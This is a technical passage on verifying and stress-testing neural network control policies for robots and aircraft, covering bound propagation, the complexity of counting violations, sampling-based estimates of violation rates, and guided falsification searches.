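ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues wrote to measure violation rates, propagates a box of inputs through the policy and compares the bounds of the action scores. If FORWARD's lower bound is above the upper bounds of both turns, the whole box violates the rule. If FORWARD's upper bound is below the lower bound of a turn, the whole box is safe. Otherwise ProVe splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. The volumes of the violating boxes add up to the violation rate.

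ProVe would have to keep splitting some boxes on the border between safe and unsafe inputs forever, so it stops at a minimum width. Corsi and colleagues set this width to the precision of the lidar for their navigation policy. Stopping there slightly overestimates the unsafe region. ProVe needs the policy's weights but, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, it doesn't need a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions.

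The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. On 15 rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft system, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, an earlier verification tool. Most of the difference came from one rule, which took Neurify over five hours and ProVe under six minutes. ProVe was slower on four rules, all of them quick to check.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. In the table, both neurons are active throughout the range from 0.5 to 1, so the lead there is 2g − (3g − 1) − 1.1, which simplifies to −g − 0.1. This lies between −1.1 and −0.6, so the second split was unnecessary. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) adds this idea to ProVe by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Where a neuron may be either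 active or inactive, the method uses two straight lines that enclose both cases.

Splitting still has an exponential worst case. If no box is settled early, halving each of nine inputs three times produces 8⁹, or 134 million, boxes. The method beats a grid only when it can settle large boxes early. Marzari and colleagues took between 3 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes to measure exact rates for three nine-input navigation policies, and their rule covered a box 35 million times smaller than the TurtleBot's forward-collision box. A one-centimetre grid over the same small box has 1.2 billion points and would take about 20 minutes at a million queries a second. All three policies had rates of at least 20%, and for rates that high the grid's approximate figure would usually be good enough.

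### How hard the problem is in general

Like ProVe, every other known method for deciding whether a network of this type has any violation takes exponentially long on some networks. *Reluplex* (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check by running it through the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

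The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. Each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not C" as 1 − C, and computes a clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C))),

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The last neuron adds up the clauses. If Q is the condition that the sum equals the number of clauses, any violating input is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A tool that could always find violations quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. (Additional neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1.)

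The search is hard because the neurons make the policy's scores a nonlinear function of its inputs. If the neurons only passed on their weighted sums, the search would reduce to linear programming, which computers do quickly, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). The TurtleBot policy has 32 neurons that can each be active or inactive, which makes at most 2³², or 4.3 billion, patterns, and the scores are linear within each one. A verification tool can discard most of the patterns in large groups, so it usually needs only seconds to check a collision rule. With 64 neurons in each of the two layers, there would be up to 2¹²⁸ patterns.

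The search can be hard even with one input. Bournez and colleagues prove that it remains NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers four neurons wide, if the number of layers can grow. Their construction encodes the values of n true-or-false variables in the digits of that input. With 20 variables, there are about a million separate places where a violation could be, some only 2 × 10⁻¹² apart. The grid formula gives k points for one input, but k would have to be enormous here.

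Measuring the violation rate is harder than finding one violation. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. The proof can use the same construction because each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input.

Counting all violations takes longer than finding one, because a search can stop at the first success while a count has to trace the entire border of the unsafe region. In their measurements, a verification tool found a violation in about 8 seconds on three ACAS Xu networks that broke a rule, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others satisfied it. Their exact counter, which calls a verification tool on each box as it splits, did not finish within 24 hours on the networks with violations. It also failed to finish on networks with five inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, and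 needed more than three hours with two inputs.

### Estimating the rate with Counting-ProVe

Since exact counting is so slow, Marzari and colleagues devised Counting-ProVe, which counts exactly in one small part of the box and scales up the answer. One run has these steps:

1. Draw random inputs from the current box and keep the ones that violate the rule.
2. Pick an input dimension and cut the box at the median of those violations, so that about half lie on each side.
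3. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, measure the exact violation rate in the piece that remains.
5. Multiply that rate by the piece's share of the original volume, and by 2ˢ to make up for the discarded halves.

Suppose three cuts leave a tenth of the volume and the violation rate there is 30%. The estimate for the whole box is 8 × 0.1 × 30%, or 24%.

The cuts will not be perfectly even, but the random choice in step 3 still gives every violating input a 1 in 2ˢ chance of ending up in the remaining piece. The estimates therefore average out at the true rate. Counting-ProVe then divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with a probability of at most 2^(−β), so a single run gives too high a figure with at most that probability. Counting-ProVe repeats the process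 t times and reports the lowest figure, which is too high only if all t figures are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of that is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%.

This gives a lower bound on the violation rate. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and hence an upper bound on the violation rate. For a small network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, the interval was 54.13% to 57.5% after 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and five runs, the procedure took 32 seconds, but the interval widened to 19%–84%.

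Marzari and colleagues compared the lower bound with exact rates, using their faster bounds for both:

| Network | Exact rate | Time | Lower bound | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu 4.3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.28% | 45 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.10% | 59 min |
| Navigation, 9 inputs | 20.88% | 4 h 20 min | 19.95% | 48 min |
| Navigation, 13 inputs | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min | 21.24% | 1 h 30 min |

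Corsi and colleagues report that Counting-ProVe gives poor estimates when the violation rate is about 1% or less, and they also ran a full verification whenever it returned a rate that low. The estimates are poor partly because random draws in the first step find few violations or none. The cuts then become uneven, and some runs end in a piece with no violations. A single such run reduces the reported lower bound to zero.

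Even if every input is safe, Counting-ProVe's upper bound on the violation rate averages at least 1.4% when β = 0.02, because dividing by 2^β lowers the average estimate of the safe rate to 98.6%. Taking the lowest safe-rate estimate from 350 runs raises the bound further. On five ACAS Xu networks that obeyed a rule everywhere, the method gave a lower bound of 0% and upper bounds of 2.26% to 2.88%. These bounds are almost no help in deciding whether a policy is completely safe, which a verification tool can settle.

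Other approximations save even more time. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduces ε-ProVe, which returns boxes that are safe with high probability. An exact check of 252 such boxes for one network found violations in two, at rates below 0.05%. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues report that mapping the unsafe region of an aircraft benchmark exactly took 6,352 seconds. Three approximate methods took 0.3 to 12.8 seconds, but each missed about 9% of the region.

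### Making the enumeration smaller

A tester without the weights cannot use any of these tools in full, but can still shrink the grid, most simply by fixing some inputs. If the two outermost beams always read 1, the 0.1 grid shrinks by a factor of 81 to 1.3 million points, but the search misses any violation that occurs only when something is beside the robot. A designer can also remove beams before training, which shrinks the grid without leaving gaps in it but gives the robot less information about its surroundings. Amir and colleagues made their policies easier to verify partly by giving them three actions instead of the five in an earlier design. Having fewer actions does not shrink the grid, because its size depends only on the inputs.

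Testing only the corners, where every input is at one end of its interval, takes 2⁹, or 512, queries. If FORWARD's lead were a weighted sum of the inputs, its highest value would always occur at a corner, so safe results at all 512 would prove the policy safe. The network's neurons make the function nonlinear, so the highest value can occur away from the corners, and safe results there are not a proof. For example, the policy with the spike between 0.6 and 0.7 is safe at all 512 corners.

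Reversing the order of the seven beams and replacing the goal angle a with 1 − a produces the mirror image of a situation, where FORWARD is just as wrong. Searching half the grid would be enough if the policy treated both situations alike, but trained policies often don't. Of the 260 policies that Amir and colleagues trained with the PPO algorithm, 196 broke the left-collision rule and 207 broke the right-collision rule, so at least 11 broke the right-collision rule but not its mirror image. Those trained with Reinforce differed far more between left and right in another test, where 120 could get stuck turning right forever and only 5 could get stuck turning left.

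A designer can force a policy to be symmetric by running the network on both the observation and its mirror image and combining the scores. Each query then takes two evaluations of the network, which cancels out the saving.

Software testers often use a more drastic reduction, known as pairwise testing. Instead of every combination of all nine inputs, the tests include every combination of values for any two of them. To build such a set for the TurtleBot, number the inputs from 0 to 8 and give each 11 values, numbered from 0 to 10. For each choice of two numbers a and b between 0 and 10, run one test in which input i takes the value numbered

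a + b·i, reduced to its remainder after division by 11.

Because 11 is a prime number, these 121 tests cover all 121 combinations of values for any two inputs. Inputs with fewer than 11 values repeat some of them. Adding a term c·i² covers all combinations of values for any three inputs in 1,331 tests, compared with 105 million tests for the full grid.

Pairwise testing always finds a violation on the grid that depends on only two inputs, as in the invented policy where only the obstacle and goal distances matter. But suppose the policy drives into an obstacle only when the middle beam reads 0.185, both neighbouring beams read 1, and the goal is one metre away at one particular angle. These conditions fix five inputs and hold at one grid point in 16,038. The 121 tests would include such a point less than 1% of the time, and the 1,331 tests about 8% of the time. Covering every combination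 of five inputs takes 11⁵, or 161,051, tests, while testing the full grid takes 650 times as many.

The number of tests needed to cover all pairs of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so pairwise testing remains feasible for a policy with thousands of lidar rays. It suits such a policy poorly, though, because the rays are so close together that every real obstacle changes many of them at once. A set of tests that covers all pairs of rays may not contain a single scan that looks like a wall.

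## Random sampling and the size of the unsafe region

When a fine grid would require too many queries, a tester can draw inputs at random instead. For the TurtleBot's forward-collision rule, the tester draws a value for each input independently and uniformly from its admissible interval, then queries the policy once with those values. As with a grid, the search needs only the action the policy chooses.

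One draw misses the unsafe region with probability 1 − v, where v is the violation rate. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of a hit, (1 − v)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − v). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − v) is close to −v for small v, the search needs about 3/v draws when v is small.

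| Violation rate v | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99.9% chance | Time for 95% at a million queries a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | 213 | 490 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 | about 13,800 | 6 milliseconds |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million | 3 seconds |

The violation rate in the first row is close to that of ACAS Xu network 4.3. Counting that network's violations exactly took nearly nine hours, but finding one by random sampling takes about 200 queries.

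The chance that a random draw lands in the unsafe region depends only on the region's volume, not on its shape or position. For example, 47 random draws have a 95% chance of finding the spike that fits between two grid points.

### Why more inputs usually mean more draws

The formula contains v and n but not the number of inputs. A policy with nine inputs and a policy with 3,600 both need 213 draws if each violates its rule on 1.4% of the admissible set, although each query takes longer on the larger network.

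However, v tends to shrink as inputs are added. If a violation needs every input to lie in one particular half of its range, each input halves v, so v = 2⁻ᵈ for d inputs. With nine inputs, v is 1 in 512, and about 1,530 draws are enough. With 17 inputs, v is 1 in 131,072, and the search needs about 393,000 draws. Milder conditions also shrink v. If a violation only needs each input to avoid a tenth of its range, v is 39% for nine inputs and 17% for 17, but about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ for 3,600.

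If a violation depends on only two inputs, however, the number of draws needed does not grow with the number of other inputs. When those two must lie in particular halves of their ranges, v is a quarter and 11 draws are enough. The invented policy with m = d + 0.5g − 0.6 has a violation rate of 15%, so 19 draws are enough, and they would still be enough if the policy received another thousand lidar rays that do not affect its output.

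Real policies fall between these cases, and dense lidar is close to the worse one when the tester draws each ray independently. Suppose a fault appears only when an object covers 20 neighbouring rays and each reads in the lowest third of its range. Independent draws produce that pattern about once in 3.5 billion tries, so the search needs about 10 billion. If the tester instead draws the position and width of a crate and lets a simulator compute the scan, all 20 readings shorten together. If one crate in 200 triggers the fault, about 600 scenes are enough.

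### What a search without hits supports

Suppose 10,000 random draws all give safe actions. If the violation rate were above 0.03%, a search of this length would have found a violation at least 95% of the time. In general, if n draws are all safe, the violation rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 6.9/n with 99.9% confidence. These limits shrink as n grows but never reach zero. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form: if at least ln δ ÷ ln R draws from a region all pass, then at least a share R of the region passes, with confidence 1 − δ.

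The confidence level describes how often the method works, which matters when a tester screens many policies. If all 780 of Amir and colleagues' policies had a violation rate exactly at the 3/n limit, the search would still find no violations in about 39. Picking out those 39 and quoting 3/n for each would be misleading.

The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction layer to TurtleBot3 policies. When the policy's speeds would take the robot too close to an obstacle or into a region marked as unsafe, the layer makes the smallest change to the speeds that prevents this. The corrected policies had no collisions in 100 simulated runs, which supports an upper limit of 3% on the chance of a collision per run. The runs contain far more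 than 100 decisions, but successive decisions in a run are closely related, so a tester can't count them as independent draws.

On a physical robot, the uncorrected policies collided in 24.9% of runs and the corrected ones in none, averaged over ten runs. Ten runs without a collision put the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate at 26%, and the limit would still be 9.5% if each of the three policies drove ten times. The improvement is probably real, since ten runs at the old collision rate would all have been collision-free only 6% of the time, but the result falls far short of the guaranteed safety that the work describes.

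If a search does find violations, the share of draws that hit is an estimate of v. Marzari and Marchesini choose their sample sizes with Hoeffding's inequality, by which

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

draws put the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 draws. For a rate of 0.05%, an error of one point is useless, and getting within 0.01 points takes 184 million draws by this formula. They attribute the high cost of measuring rare violations to the counting problem itself. Much of it comes from the inequality, though, which allows for the worst case of a rate near 50%. The ordinary binomial calculation for a rate of 0.05% gives about 190,000 draws.

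### Inputs drawn at random and inputs met while driving

The 3/n limit holds only for the distribution that produced the draws, and a moving robot's inputs are not uniform draws.

The invented policy shows how much the two can differ. It moves forward whenever d + 0.5g is above 0.6, where d is the distance in metres to a post straight ahead and g is the distance in metres to the goal. Suppose every test run starts 0.8 metres from the post, with the goal 0.2 metres behind the post, and ends when the robot turns away. Then g = d + 0.2 throughout the run, and the policy moves forward as long as d is above a third of a metre.

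| Decision | d | g | d + 0.5g | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.30 | FORWARD |
| 2 to 9 | 0.75 to 0.40 | 0.95 to 0.60 | 1.225 to 0.70 | FORWARD |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.625 | FORWARD |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | turn |

The collision rule covers distances from 0.135 to 0.185, but the robot never gets closer than 0.30. A million such runs would produce no violation, although uniform sampling has a 95% chance of finding one within 19 draws.

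The fault is still dangerous. If the same robot starts 20 centimetres from a post, with the goal 80 centimetres behind the post, the policy moves forward, receives d = 0.15 and g = 0.95 at the next decision, and moves forward again. Someone could create this situation by setting down a box in front of a moving robot.

Uniform sampling can also miss a failure that the robot meets often. Suppose a policy fails only at a post in a corridor of one particular width, where each of the other six beams must read within a centimetre of a certain value. That interval is a fortieth of each beam's range, so uniform sampling produces the combination about once in 4.1 billion draws. A robot that patrols such a corridor may receive those readings every day.

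If no part of the input range comes up more than κ times as often in driving as in uniform draws, the violation rate in driving is at most κ times the rate in uniform draws. For the corridor, κ can be in the billions, which makes this limit useless. A tester who wants to know how often a robot will act unsafely in a certain building has to sample runs from that building, while uniform draws are better for finding faults that ordinary runs rarely or never reach.

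### Spreading the draws more evenly

Independent draws leave gaps and clusters by chance. *Stratified sampling* divides the admissible set into n cells of equal volume and takes one random draw from each. This never lowers the chance of a hit compared with n independent draws. If cell j has a violation rate of vⱼ, all the draws miss with probability (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ). The cell rates average to the overall rate v, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The chance of missing is therefore at most (1 − v)ⁿ, and the limit of 3/n still holds. But every cell needs a draw, and halving the range of each input makes 512 cells for nine inputs and 131,072 for 17.

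*Latin hypercube sampling* can need fewer draws. For n draws, it cuts every input's interval into n slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. In the spike example, 32 draws always find the fault, because at least one slice of the goal distance lies wholly inside it. The method spreads the draws evenly over each input separately, so it can do worse than independent draws when a violation depends on a combination of inputs. If a policy fails when two inputs are both in the lower half or both in the upper half of their intervals, two Latin hypercube draws miss the failure half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two independent draws.

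*Low-discrepancy sequences* use a fixed formula to place each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. For the first input, the Halton sequence runs through 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on. It uses thirds for the second input, fifths for the third, and the following prime numbers for the rest. With few inputs, these sequences often estimate a violation rate more accurately than random draws. With nine inputs, the eighth uses 19ths and the ninth uses 23rds, so both rise together for the first 18 points and most combinations of the two go untested. Because the points are not random, finding no violations among n of them does not support the 3/n limit.

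### Turning samples into safe regions

A violation rate doesn't tell a tester where the violations are. ε-ProVe, which *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* introduced in 2023, uses sampling to map them:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the current box and query the policy on each.
2. If every answer is safe, mark the box as safe. If every answer breaks the rule, mark it as unsafe.
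3. If the answers are mixed, cut the box in two and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. After a set number of cuts, leave any box that is still mixed undecided.

The procedure resembles ProVe's, but it uses samples instead of bounds computed from the weights. Each decision depends only on which samples broke the rule, so a tester who sees only the policy's actions can use it. The paper compares five ways of cutting, and the best is to cut on the input and at the position that best separate the safe samples from the violations.

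The guarantee for each box comes from the zero-hit formula, in the form Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the rule, the probability that n random draws are all safe is below Rⁿ. The experiments used R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, which makes this bound about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even across 10,000 boxes, the probability that at least one box with more than 0.5% violations passes as safe is therefore below 0.1%.

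A box marked as safe can still contain violations. If they fill 0.01% of a box, 3,500 draws miss them 70% of the time. In the exact check of 252 boxes described earlier, the worst box had a rate of 0.0488%, about a tenth of what the guarantee allows. (The paper gives the allowance there as 0.05%, but 1 − R is 0.5%.)

ε-ProVe also handled networks larger than the TurtleBot policy. On three navigation networks with 22 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and five actions, it gave these results, next to the safe share among a million uniform draws:

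| Network | Safe boxes | Share marked safe | Time | Safe share by uniform draws | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MN 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% | 0.6 s |
| MN 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% | 0.4 s |
| MN 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% | 0.4 s |

Uniform sampling estimates the violation rate over a hundred times faster. The slower method takes an extra minute but also produces a list of boxes. A verification tool confirmed that the second network had no violations, which sampling could not have proved.

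The method is also guaranteed to find most of the safe region, but this guarantee weakens quickly as inputs are added. If the safe region consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box ε-ProVe can make, the guaranteed share with d inputs is ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ. For k = 20, that is 39% with nine inputs and 10% with 22. The theorem also requires the tolerated 0.5% to be less than the smallest box's share of the whole volume, which would typically be about 1 in 262,000 after the 18 cuts used in the experiments. The guarantee therefore did not cover the navigation experiments, although ε-ProVe found about 95% of the safe region in them.

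### Fewer and larger boxes

Cutting one box again and again can produce thousands of fragments. RF-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for larger boxes with many shallow decision trees:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs and record whether each has the property of interest, such as a safe action.
2. Train a set of decision trees on random subsets of these draws. Each tree divides the input range into boxes by up to five successive yes-or-no questions about single inputs.
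3. Keep the boxes in which every recorded draw has the property.
4. Test each of them with new draws and discard it if a single draw fails.
5. Add the boxes from one tree after another until together they cover the desired share of the region.

With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, the test in step 4 takes 1,379 draws. For a simulated moon lander, the test reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from 3.54% to 0.3%.

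The goal for three methods was to cover 90% of the target region for Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft formation task. PREMAP uses the network's weights and returns no inputs outside that region.

| Method | Boxes | Share covered | Wrong inputs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

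ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching the target.

RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so among 1,000 bad candidates one might pass. Making the guarantee hold for all 1,000 at once would take 2,757 draws per box instead of 1,379. The number only doubles because it grows logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks. A harder problem to fix is that RF-ProVe skips the new draws if a box already contains 1,379 of the original ones. The tree used those same draws to set the edges of the box, so they are not an independent test of it.

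### Sampling inside the network

Testers who have the weights can also combine sampling with computed bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents a method, PT-LiRPA, that samples inputs and records the lowest and highest value that enters each neuron. It then encloses each neuron between two straight lines using these observed ranges instead of the wider computed ones, which gives tighter bounds on the output. On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified disturbances up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods could, with at least 99% confidence.

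The ranges have to hold for all neurons together, which raises the number of draws needed. The paper's formula gives about 26,000 draws per neuron, or some 830,000 in total, for a network with 32 neurons, like the TurtleBot's, to have 99% confidence that the ranges hold for 99% of inputs. The formula is a little optimistic because it gives the confidence for only one end of each range. With 459 draws and R = 99%, one end holds with 99% confidence, but both ends hold together with only 94% confidence.

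Wilks's result also limits only how many inputs fall outside a range, not how far. A rare input could push a neuron well past its observed maximum and change the action. PT-LiRPA therefore adds estimates of how large such errors are, based on extreme value statistics.

### Policies with a memory

RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini's 2026 method, fixes the robot's situation, draws memory contents at random, and uses a classifier to filter out implausible ones. On the 4 × 4 grid, 127,359 of a million draws passed the filter. The calculation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 223 seconds for an exact one. Its estimate of 1.42% had an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence. On the 16 × 16 grid, the exact calculation did not finish in 45 minutes.

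The estimate there was 0.79%, with an error bound of 2.61 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the classifier, which was 98.36% accurate on this grid, and drawing more samples would not remove it. The filter also treats all plausible memories alike, whether the robot has them on every run or once in a thousand. The result is therefore the share of plausible memories that lead to an unsafe action, which can differ from how often the robot takes one.

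## Guided search that learns from earlier queries

A *guided search* uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so it can reach a fault in fewer trials than random sampling, which draws each input independently of earlier results. This works only if those results show which inputs come closer to a fault.

### Why a yes-or-no answer gives no direction

If the tester learns only whether each input breaks the rule, guided search does no better than random sampling until it finds the first violation, because every query before then returns the same answer. If the inputs that break the rule make up a millionth of the admissible set, finding the first one will take about a million queries.

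A graded score solves this by ranking the safe inputs. For a single decision, the score can be FORWARD's lead, which is its action score minus the higher of the two turn scores. A lead of −0.01 is closer to a violation than a lead of −0.2, so the search tries more inputs like the first. For a rollout, the score can be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle. A run that clears a post by 3 centimetres is a better starting point than one that clears it by 50. Computing the lead requires access to the action scores, while computing the distance requires only a simulator that reports positions.

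A score can guide the search only if it improves as inputs get closer to the fault. In the spike example, FORWARD's lead is −1 everywhere except between goal distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so a search that starts outside that interval has no change in score to follow. A score based on distance to obstacles can also mislead, because a robot that follows a corridor 10 centimetres from the wall registers a near miss at every step even if it never touches anything.

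In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of score affects the number of collisions a search finds. They changed the path of another vehicle in recorded traffic scenes to try to make a self-driving system plan a route that hit something. The system's plans led to a collision in 8.5% of the original scenes. Searching for the smallest distance raised this to 13.5%. A score that added up collision costs over the whole plan, plus the plan's deviation from what a human driver had done, raised it to 32.0%.

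### Scores for rules that extend over time

Signal Temporal Logic can also turn a rule about a whole run into one number. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a TurtleBot3 policy with 24 lidar readings and five turning speeds, treating the policy as a black box. Under one of its rules, a robot within half a metre of an obstacle must get away again within 50 steps. Each moment in a run is given a value, which is the greatest clearance the robot reaches in the following 50 steps minus 0.5 metres. The lowest of these values is the run's score. A score of −0.23 means that during some stretch of 50 steps the robot never got more than 27 centimetres from an obstacle.

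Sakano and colleagues gave such scores to the policy's designers, who changed the reward and trained the policy further. The share of runs that obeyed the rule rose from 45% to 67%, but the worst violation was almost as severe as before, with its score moving only from −0.23 to −0.22. ROVER scores the runs it is given and does not search for bad ones, so an even worse run may exist. A guided search could use the same scores to look for it.

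A run automatically satisfies a rule of the form "if A happens, do B" when A never happens, so a search for violations must also make A happen. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, faced this problem with the rules for ships that meet at sea. A ship must give way in certain encounters, but most random scenarios contain no such encounter. Their score therefore has two stages. Before an encounter, it measures how far the two ships are from having one. During an encounter, it measures how close the tested ship is to breaking the rule. They also converted distances, angles and speeds into approximate times, since a quantity with large numbers could otherwise dominate the score.

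The search chose the other ship's movements, which had to be legal themselves, and Müller and colleagues trained the policy on the scenarios it produced. They compared three optimisers with a baseline policy trained on random scenarios:

| Result | Random training scenarios | Searched training scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the rules in encounters, random tests | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
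| Obeys the rules in encounters, searched tests | 35.9% | 71.7% to 73.3% |
| Reaches its goal, random tests | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |

The ranges cover the three optimisers, which did almost equally well. The loss in goal-reaching is large. A ship could also improve its record by staying away from difficult traffic. On the random tests, these policies got into encounters more often than the baseline (in 33% to 38% of scenarios, against 21%), so staying away from traffic doesn't explain the gain there. On the searched tests, they got into encounters less often (47% to 50%, against 66%), so staying away may explain part of that gain.

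### One round of evolutionary search

An *evolutionary search* keeps a group of inputs, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining and slightly changing the best. Take a second invented policy with the same two inputs as before, the distance d to an obstacle ahead (0.135 to 0.185) and the distance g to the goal (0.2 to 1). Its lead for FORWARD is

m = 0.01 − 2|d − 0.16| − 0.5|g − 0.7|.

The policy drives at the obstacle only in a small diamond around d = 0.16, g = 0.7, which fills 0.5% of the admissible set. Random draws take 200 queries on average to hit it. The evolutionary search starts with four random inputs:

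| Input | d | g | FORWARD's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.140 | 0.30 | −0.230 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.90 | −0.110 |
| C | 0.165 | 0.35 | −0.175 |
| D | 0.180 | 0.60 | −0.080 |

One round then goes as follows:

1. Select the two inputs with the highest leads, B and D, as parents.
2. Exchange their values of g, which gives the inputs (0.150, 0.60) and (0.180, 0.90).
3. Add a small random change to each number, which gives, for example, (0.158, 0.66) and (0.174, 0.85).
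4. Query the policy on both. The leads are −0.014 and −0.093.
5. Keep the best four of the six inputs for the next round.

The best lead has gone from −0.080 to −0.014 after six queries. If the next round happens to change (0.158, 0.66) to (0.159, 0.69), the lead becomes 0.003 and the search has found a violation. The random changes in this example were lucky. Many changes make an input worse, and the search then wastes a query and drops the result.

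### One round of Bayesian optimisation

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts a score for every untested input, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested inputs. The search then queries the input with the best optimistic estimate, such as the prediction plus twice the uncertainty. This favours inputs with good predicted scores and inputs with high uncertainty.

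The table below applies this to three candidates after the same four queries, A to D. The model is the usual choice, a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores. Here the similarity fades over about 0.4 of each input's range, and scores typically vary by 0.1 around their average.

| Candidate (d, g) | Predicted lead | Uncertainty | Optimistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
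| (0.185, 1.00) | −0.102 | 0.086 | 0.070 |
| (0.165, 0.75) | −0.094 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| (0.145, 0.25) | −0.232 | 0.023 | −0.187 |

The search picks the corner (0.185, 1.00) because none of the four tested inputs is near it, even though its predicted lead is not the highest. The policy's actual lead there is −0.19. The model then lowers its predictions around that corner, and (0.165, 0.75) now has the highest optimistic estimate of the three, −0.010. Its actual lead is −0.025, the highest so far. A real program would compare thousands of candidates each time instead of three.

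Bayesian optimisation takes time to choose each input. If each choice takes a hundredth of a second, a tester who can query the TurtleBot policy a million times a second could have tried 10,000 random inputs instead. Bayesian optimisation is therefore a poor choice for testing single decisions by a small network. It is worthwhile when each trial is a rollout that takes seconds or minutes.

### What happens as inputs are added

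Evolutionary search slows down as inputs are added because a random change to many inputs at once usually improves some and worsens others, so the changes have to be smaller and the search needs more rounds. On a smooth score with a single peak, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, far more slowly than with a grid search. If the score has many peaks, all the candidates can gather around one that contains no violation, and the tester has to restart from different input values.

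Bayesian optimisation has more trouble with many inputs, because its model is informative only near points it has already tried. A handful of queries can cover two inputs, but the number needed to avoid large gaps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The standard calculation also takes about eight times as long whenever the number of past queries doubles. People usually use the method for up to about 20 inputs. The nine-input TurtleBot policy is within that range, but a policy with 3,600 lidar distances is far outside it, unless the search varies simulated scenes instead of single readings.

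Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when their search moved more vehicles. The self-driving system's plans led to a collision in 32.0% of scenes with one vehicle, 33.5% with two, and 26.9% with five, although a search over five vehicles could in principle leave four of them almost unchanged. They suggest that the five-vehicle search had too few physically possible combinations of paths to choose from.

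### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

If a policy almost never fails and the tester sees only whether each run failed, the search has no graded score to guide it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by using data from the policy's training. Earlier versions of the policy fail much more often, so the tester can use their failures to identify difficult situations.

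They tested policies in two simulators. In one, a policy drives a racing car, and a failure is any collision with a wall. Twelve numbers describe the shape of the track. In the other, a policy keeps a humanoid body with 21 joint movements standing, and a failure is a fall. The tester chooses the track or the starting pose and then runs the policy. The search has three steps:

1. Collect the starting situations and outcomes from the later part of training (the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid), and note how far along training was and how much random noise was added to the actions.
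2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from this information.
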